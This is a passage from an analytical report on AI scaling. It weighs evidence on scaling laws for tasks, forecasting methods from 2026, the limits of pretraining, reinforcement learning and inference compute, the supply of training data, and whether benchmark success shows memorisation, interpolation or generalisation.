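| Llama, trained on C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
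| Mamba, trained on C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |

The two Llama models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, is much better at predicting the benchmark answers. Its loss on the exam questions in MMLU is 2.24, compared with 5.33 for the model trained on C4. The C4 models have nearly equal losses despite their different architectures.

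Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) later called this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in *Small-Scale Experiments*, perplexity being another way of expressing loss. They take it to mean that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. That claim is stronger than the finding of Mayilvahanan's team, who measured loss on correct answers, not accuracy. One of that team's Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the predicted curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite an exception from Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that gradually making a model deeper during training markedly changed how its loss translated into accuracy.

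Even if the stronger version is right, performance on most tasks could still scale irregularly. Suppose that models score 40% on a benchmark when their loss is 3.0, 30% when it is 2.8 and 50% when it is 2.6. Any two models with the same loss get the same score, so the correspondence holds perfectly. But a researcher whose best model has a loss of 2.8 would see scores falling and probably predict a further decline. Even if we know that equally good predictors of text have equal abilities, we can't infer from this alone what a better predictor will be able to do.

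The success of Krajewski's team is compatible with the 39% figure for other reasons. Their formula allows for the S-shaped curves that Lourie, Hu and Cho classed as breakthroughs. They also used one recipe and 12 popular benchmarks, and excluded results close to chance, where irregular behaviour is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept all 46 tasks and required a straight line. Differences in training data can't be the whole explanation, because most of those tasks failed to scale predictably even when the training data and the text used to measure loss stayed the same.

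Poor tuning may explain some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers varied hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, in models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They could see no scaling law even for loss when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers argue that scaling laws for tasks inherit these difficulties and add others. Better tuning might therefore make some of the 28 irregular tasks predictable, although the researchers accept that choosing metrics carefully cannot remove all of the irregularity.

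### Forecasting methods from 2026

Several teams have stopped looking for a single formula that converts loss into accuracy. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how other models' scores will develop. They trained it on 144 training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the accuracies so far and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. Given the first 20% of the run, it predicts the accuracies for the remaining 80%.

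Its predictions were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which assume an S-shaped relation between loss and accuracy. Hu's team gave the logistic laws an advantage by supplying the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that uses past accuracies, and only 10% from the detailed token probabilities. On 13 tasks that were not in its training data, the network still beat logistic laws that the team had fitted to those tasks.

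An error of two points is less impressive on benchmarks where scores hardly vary. Hu and colleagues included a baseline that always predicts a task's average score from the training data. On BoolQ, the baseline's error was 7.0 points and the network's was 5.3, a modest gain. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the network cut the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. The method also works only once a training run has started, so a developer can't use it beforehand to predict what a much larger model would be able to do.

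Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced an observational scaling law in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Researchers derive such a law from the results of many models that others have released, instead of training models themselves. Zhang's team gathered about 7,000 sets of results, mostly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimated the score that developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute after adapting the model with further training. They call this score a "capability boundary", and 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed it.

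They fitted each boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, professional knowledge and two kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict how well the best models do, but less than one might expect on this measure.

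Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept exceeding the old boundary. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Because model size was fixed in these comparisons, the gains could have come from longer training, better data or improvements made after pretraining, but not from more parameters. A curve fitted to the early models would not have predicted them.

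Zhang and colleagues also reduced the benchmark scores to three underlying factors, which accounted for about 95% of the variation between models. Only the largest factor rose clearly with compute. More compute seems to raise performance generally, while many of the differences in models' particular strengths have other causes.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Arkil Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict worked solutions to the kind of problem being forecast, instead of general text. An expert, in this case a strong AI model, wrote the solutions, and the team measured how well each model predicted every token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when shown them. The team computed 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices,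 and combined them into a score.

To test the score, they chose the combination using four reasoning benchmarks and 60% of the models, then used it to rank all the models on two other benchmarks. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave only 0.36. This does not conflict with Mayilvahanan's result, because the models came from six families and differed in their training.

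None of these methods predicts what a much larger frontier model will be able to do, as the table shows.

| Study | Models covered | What it predicts, and how far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 17 billion parameters | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks, at up to 6.7 times the compute |
| Hu and colleagues | 90 million to 1 billion parameters for fitting, up to 12 billion for testing | Accuracy on 66 tasks, for the last 80% of a training run |
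| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 results, mostly from open-weight models | The attainable score on six benchmarks in the next period, within the range of compute already observed |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters | The ranking of models on unseen benchmarks; in a separate test, accuracy at up to 18 times the compute |

The largest run by Krajewski's team used about 4×10^22 FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Zhang's team did fit a boundary to closed frontier models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only to scores that already existed. OpenAI made a forecast at the frontier before it released GPT-4 in 2023. According to Krajewski's team, OpenAI used models trained with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI also noted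 that performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

### How strong the claim is

There is good evidence that scale improves capabilities on average. Several teams, using different models and methods, have found that when developers add compute and keep the recipe and data fixed, average performance on a broad set of tasks rises, and researchers can often predict by how much.

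The evidence from scaling laws is much weaker when used to predict a specific ability. The best forecasts for single tasks rely on small models that already beat chance, a training run already in progress, or scores from models with similar compute. None of these is available for an ability that no current model shows any sign of having. Patel's method may detect earlier signs, but someone must supply worked solutions.

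Whether evidence about average performance is enough depends on the definition of AGI. A system could fail at some jobs and still count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. Under the psychological definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a missing ability counts against a system however high its average. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score rose while the score for long-term memory stayed at zero. A rising average is therefore weaker evidence that a model will reach AGI under their definition than under OpenAI's.

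These laws also can't predict abilities that nobody has a test for. Without a way to score judgements about which research questions deserve ten years of work, for example, there is no curve to extrapolate to larger models. This limits sceptics as much as advocates. A critic who says scale will never bring a particular ability is also making a forecast about a single task, the kind researchers find hardest to get right.

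## Which kinds of compute produced the recent gains

AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, but that supports the scaling thesis only as far as scaling caused the improvement. Over the same period, developers pretrained some larger models, put far more compute into reinforcement learning, let models use more inference compute, and found better algorithms and data. They publish little about how much each change contributed, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, benchmark scores and the occasional published chart.

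### The pause in pretraining

According to *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, 2024), The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices given in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, 2025).

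GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, but it scored about as well as the trend in pretraining compute predicted, or better, according to the blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. tmychow extrapolated that trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences in the models' scores mostly reflect pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold one should have brought only about half a generation's progress.

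Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *How to Update if Pre-Training is Dead* (2025), thought GPT-4.5 should be compared with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 rather than GPT-4. He estimated that these two recent Chinese models had used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. After adjusting for differences in design and length of training, he put GPT-4.5's compute advantage at 70 to 140 times. He considered this comparison a better guide to what the much larger training systems of 2028–2030 might achieve. But the DeepSeek model had also been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either.

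GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had never happened between successive GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance after cutting pretraining to $20 million. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

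OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the post-training data. Transformer reports an estimate that GPT-4's training took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would need over 800,000 of them for the same period. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve customers and run experiments.

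The claim that pretraining "hit a wall" could mean that the law for loss broke down, that developers stopped enlarging their training runs, or that each tenfold increase became less useful. There is good evidence that the runs grew more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Nothing in GPT-4.5's results suggests that the law for loss failed. It is harder to say whether extra pretraining has become less useful, because developers had found other ways to improve models that took less compute.

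### Larger models in 2026

The evidence that developers returned to larger pretraining runs in 2026 is indirect. OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4 and gave it a later knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Contributors to online forums infer from this that it is a new, larger pretrained model. One of them recalled Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saying in an interview that he thinks of it as a new pretrain. That would be a company statement, but it is vague and second-hand. Forum contributors also think that Anthropic pretrained Claude Mythos at a much larger scale than its earlier models, and some cite Mythos as proof that scaling up pretraining still improves models.

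These inferences are plausible, but companies can raise prices for other reasons, and none of the forum arguments rests on a disclosed amount of compute. The two models may also differ from their predecessors in reinforcement learning, data and algorithms. We therefore can't determine from their scores how much the extra pretraining contributed, even if the forum contributors are right about the models' size.

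Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and the researcher You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the release alone doesn't show whether either forecast was right.

### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

On the whole-recipe reading, reinforcement learning is part of the scaling thesis, so what matters is whether it too improves predictably with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this, a GPU-hour being one chip running for an hour. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them as training continued. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

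R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the rate rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 2, close to the value Khatri's team measured for their best recipe. It reaches 40% when C equals M, 52% at twice that compute, 58% at four times and 59.6% at ten times. Further training of the same kind could then add less than half a point. Pretraining loss also has a floor, but models approach it far more slowly. With Chinchilla's published constants, a hundredfold increase in compute removes only half of the loss above that floor.

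Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. Amodei's remark that reinforcement learning shows the same scaling as pretraining is therefore fair if he means that progress is predictable, but misleading if he means that developers can keep adding compute to one model and dataset and get similar gains.

Some changes to a reinforcement-learning run can raise its performance ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model reason for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. A developer whose run is near its ceiling may therefore need a better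 pretrained model to make further progress, which makes it hard to separate the scaling of pretraining from the scaling of reinforcement learning.

The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve mainly measures success on problems similar to those used in training. Khatri and colleagues saw similar trends on an outside mathematics competition. But when they used small training batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early even as scores on the held-back problems kept rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also fitted curves to reinforcement-learning runs, and found that the curves' reliability depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

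### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes models better at using what they learned in pretraining, pretraining still limits what they can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this is so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves more problems than another on the first attempt may solve fewer when both get many attempts.

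| Model | Success rate per attempt, problem A | Success rate per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their original versions when allowed few attempts, but fewer when allowed many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the originals. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

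Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

Later results are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Their results usually matched those of Yue's team, particularly in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that one of the models rarely solved before training, that model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming contests, the share of problems solved within many attempts changed in opposite directions depending on whether the team trained on mathematics alone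 or added programming problems.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted one model's answers by strategy, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which fits Yue's account. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new. If it used a strategy 3% of the time, there would be a 61% chance that none of its 16 answers used that strategy.

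Greater coverage doesn't prove that a model has gained an ability. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. The model can now solve the problem in practice, but only because training made a correct answer it could already produce more likely. Cheng's team proved that such reweighting can increase or reduce coverage in a simplified model of reasoning with no new strategies.

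The distinction therefore matters less for some purposes than the dispute suggests. One correct answer among a thousand is useless to a user who can't recognise it. On long tasks, success depends mostly on reliability because errors accumulate. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on tasks of 100 essential steps from 37% to 90%. OpenAI defines AGI by performance at work, so under its definition that improvement counts in full. Yue's results are a bigger problem for anyone who expects reinforcement learning to supply ideas that pretraining didn't.

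### Ord's case for inference compute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that most of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it started from. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used, then read off the score it would get with the same number of tokens as the older model. He credited any advantage at that point to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to inference compute.

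| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer reasoning, in points | Share from inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, and whoever runs the model pays for them with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

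The shares come from one pair of models and don't cleanly separate the causes. Sonnet 3.7 could use the extra tokens productively because Anthropic had trained it to. Without that training, a larger token budget might have been worth little, and the training would have produced a much smaller gain on a smaller budget. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning possible, so his figures are best read as showing where the costs fall.

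His other argument concerns how far reinforcement learning can still go. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute. From them and some earlier estimates he derived an exchange rate in four steps:

1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
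2. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Earlier estimates suggest that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
4. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching that step would take a 1,000,000-fold increase.

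Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information per token. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens attempting a mathematics problem and learn only whether its answer was right.

Developers could tolerate this while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it takes 1% of the compute used for pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, which xAI suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. By his conversion, that produced roughly one GPT-sized step. He thinks a second is out of reach because it would multiply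 total training compute by about a million.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Better training methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, which used far less compute than o1, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. Doubling the slope halves the exponent, so the 10,000-fold increase would become hundredfold and the millionfold increase thousandfold. An estimate that changes this much with one uncertain input is weak support for the view that reinforcement learning is nearly exhausted, though even a thousandfold increase would be very expensive.

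### Longer thinking and longer tasks

High inference costs may also be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but Epoch AI calculates that the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It also warns that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which could exaggerate the trend.

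Falling costs help users of existing abilities more than they help forecasters, who need to know what the next ability will cost when it first appears. Ord worries that this initial cost keeps rising.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that higher spending may just reflect bigger tasks. An AI system that uses ten times as many tokens on a ten-hour job as on a one-hour job is no less efficient, since a person would also take ten times as long. The article uses "inference scaling" only for cases where the AI system's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. Gains of that kind must eventually stop because the AI system comes to cost more than the person, but this limit doesn't apply to longer tasks done at a constant fraction of human cost.

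The article suggests that most progress in 2025 came from models handling longer tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its graphs use invented data for illustration, so its claim is an informed opinion. Ord proposes much the same test in his work on the cost of AI agents. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete (their time horizon) triples each year and the cost triples too, agents stay as competitive with people as before. If costs grow faster, agents become less competitive. Both sides would therefore accept comparing the growth of cost with the growth of the time horizon.

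Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. That is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Ord's percentages, in which training does little more than let models think for longer. Ord concludes that inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, the difference between more time and more intelligence would matter only through its effect on cost.

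### Better methods and the supply of text

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result, such as Epoch's tenfold saving from reasoning techniques. It is less clear how much progress came from changes to the core learning algorithm. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits the Transformer with a huge improvement and all later changes of this kind with perhaps another factor of ten since 2018, though its author admits to not being an expert. Whatever the correct figure, the results of Zhang's team are consistent with large gains of some other kind, since the best scores on hard mathematics problems rose steeply at a fixed model size.

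Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who wrote the essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, welcomes this shift. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as saying that "less reliable gains from compute" make her field interesting again. GPT-5 fits her view because it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less training compute.

But developing new ideas also takes compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship model's final training run got smaller. Some of what looks like progress without scaling therefore came from people who had a great deal of compute to test their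 ideas. Khatri's team also found that some methods that seemed better in small runs did worse in large ones, so researchers without much compute may pick the wrong methods.

Data is a more definite limit on the pretraining-only reading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths* (2024), on their blog AI Snake Oil, that companies were already using all the readily available sources. They considered YouTube, whose 150 billion minutes of video would contain about 22 trillion words if people talked throughout at 150 words a minute. But most of the video has little or no usable speech, so they estimated that transcripts would provide far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3, even before anyone removed duplicates and poor material.

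The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much a fixed supply of text would limit performance. With the published constants and 15 trillion tokens, the data penalty is 0.084 nats, so an infinitely large model trained on that text would still have about a third of Chinchilla's excess loss. Ten times as much text would lower the penalty to 0.044 nats. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to ask when text will "run out", because developers can always get more at a higher price. They can also filter it better, which raises performance without adding tokens.

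Narayanan and Kapoor doubted in 2024 that synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, could replace human text in bulk. They thought developers were using it to fill particular gaps. They compared it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Self-play works in a game because the rules determine who has won. They expected it not to work for most other subjects, but named programming as a possible exception.

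Developers have since applied a similar idea to programming and mathematics, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They can extend the benefit to other models through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's reasoning. These methods have made synthetic data much more important than it was in 2024. But they require a checker or a stronger model, and neither is available for much of what people write about. They also make total training compute harder to measure, because the compute used to produce synthetic data may not be counted for the model that learns from it, as Epoch AI notes.

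### The "wall" forecasts

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022. In Fortune (2025), he recalled warning that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the decades-long trend in chip production. Leading figures in the field mocked him. Altman asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied there was a wall.

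Marcus's essay was premature but reasonable as a forecast about pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following year, with about as large an increase in compute as the previous step, so pretraining had not yet hit the wall in his title. Something like the trouble he expected arrived in late 2024, when developers found that larger pretraining runs were no longer the best use of their money. But they changed course largely because post-training offered more improvement for the money and chips were scarce, and GPT-4.5 seems to have improved about as much as expected from its compute. The essay's warning that the trend might not hold forever applies to any trend, and it can't be proved wrong because it doesn't specify when the slowdown would come or how large it would be.

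The forecast did badly if it is read as covering the whole training recipe. Its title was about deep learning, and reasoning models are deep learning systems trained with reinforcement learning. In *A new AI scaling law shell game*, Marcus objects that advocates replaced one failing law with three, for pretraining, post-training and inference, and that the new ones are also just empirical generalisations. He is right that they aren't laws of nature, but Khatri's team used such a generalisation to predict the second half of a training run from the first, and that prediction could have turned out wrong.

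In 2026, Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cited two projects as further support: a new Meta model that he judged good but not great, and xAI, which Elon Musk admitted was "not built right first time around". These cases are good evidence that compute alone can't give a company the lead, but weaker evidence on whether compute helps, because the rival companies used different methods and data. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University similarly suggested to the publication Transformer that xAI, with Grok 4, had tried to "brute force" a result that also depended on better algorithms.

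Narayanan and Kapoor were more careful, writing in 2024 that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be finished, and that nobody could tell which from the trend line. They expected developers to favour smaller models trained for longer, because cost was limiting adoption more than ability was. GPT-5 fit that prediction a year later, though the forum inferences about GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos, if correct, suggest that the preference for smaller models didn't last. They also argued that a plateau was coming partly because language models did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks, but reasoning models such as o3 soon did much better on one of those tests, ARC-AGI.

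Their firmest prediction was that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". If "scaling alone" means larger models and more text, events have supported them, since every leading developer now relies on reinforcement learning and inference compute as well. But this also makes the prediction much less informative, because hardly anyone is still trying to reach AGI that way. If the phrase also covers scaling reinforcement learning and inference compute, their arguments about the supply of text and the falling size of models don't establish the prediction, because both methods improved performance without needing more human text or larger models.

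## Memorisation, interpolation and generalisation in benchmark results

The third step in the argument from compute to AGI is that success on tests shows generalisation, meaning success on cases that differ from those in training. Critics often reply that a language model has memorised the answers, or that it "only interpolates" between examples it has seen. Memorisation is fairly easy to test for, because a memorised answer is little help once someone changes the question. Interpolation is harder to test for, partly because the word has more than one meaning.

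### Four routes to the same answer

A model's correct answer to a school maths problem can show different things, depending on what its training data contained. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and the model must find the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

| Kind of success | What the training data contained |
|---|---|
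| Memorisation | This very problem, with the answer 190 |
| Interpolation | Many problems of the same form, some with smaller numbers and some with larger ones |
| Extrapolation | Only smaller or shorter problems, such as harvests of up to 20 kiwis over two days |
| Compositional generalisation | Some problems about adding daily totals and others about doubling, but none that combined the two |

Every row except the first describes a kind of generalisation. The rows classify successes by their distance from the training data, not by how the model works inside. A model that had learned the general procedure (work out each day's harvest, then add) would succeed in all four cases.

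The model prints "190" every time, so its answer doesn't show which row applies. To find out, an outsider would need to see the training data, and the developers of leading models keep most of it private. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence, such as whether the model still succeeds when they change the numbers.

### What "it only interpolates" could mean

In mathematics, a model interpolates if a new case lies inside the convex hull of its training data, and extrapolates if the case lies outside it. If each problem is described by one measurement, such as its largest number, the hull is the range that the training problems cover. When that range is 10 to 100, a new problem with a largest number of 58 falls inside it and one with 4,000 falls outside. With two measurements, each problem is a point on a sheet of paper, and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around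 all the training points. The same definition extends to any number of measurements.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that by this definition neural networks hardly ever interpolate. A new case lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training case in at least one direction, and data with hundreds of measurements per case has so many directions that this almost always happens. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 implies that about 2^(d/2)/d training cases are needed before a new case is likely to fall inside the hull. The theorem is exact only as d grows without limit, but it gives about 11 trillion cases for 100 dimensions and 6×10^27 for 200, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

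Balestriero's team expected critics to argue that interpolation happens in a network's internal representation of an image, not among the raw pixels. They therefore used a trained image network's representations to check how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, at least 90% did. With 30, between 0% and 14% did, depending on the dataset.

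The claim that networks merely interpolate is false on this definition, but that shows little about their ability to generalise, because a copy of a training photograph with faint random noise added would usually count as extrapolation too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions a model has to extrapolate even when its test cases come from the same source as its training data.

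Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defended the critics. He compressed the 128-dimensional internal representations of small image classifiers and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. However, an image's closeness to training examples was a better predictor of whether the network would classify it correctly than whether it lay inside the hull. His networks recognised handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not carry over to language models.

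Whether a model interpolates therefore depends on which space one looks at, so critics should state their claim in terms of distance from the training data rather than the convex hull. They could claim that accuracy falls as problems move away from the training data in some specified respect, and that scaling helps only by adding training examples closer to the test problems. For instance, a critic might predict that a model of any size will fail on problems with more steps than any in its training data, and experiments can refute that prediction. If the critic instead calls every success interpolation in some hidden space that nobody can measure, no result could count against the claim, and the claim gives no reason to expect failure on any problem.

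### Altered questions

A model can score well on a test by using a cue that the test's designers never noticed. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2018 case in which a neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Removing the rulers would have exposed the problem, which more photographs of the same kind would not have done.

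In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, all solvable by the same steps as the original. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than their average on the new versions, often by more than the typical variation between versions. One would expect this gap if the models had seen some of the original questions in training. The gap was negligible for GPT-4o, however.

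The team also found that a model's score varied from one set of versions to another, and took this as a sign that its reasoning was fragile. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were over 12 points apart. But chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gap would be somewhat smaller if the questions differed in difficulty.

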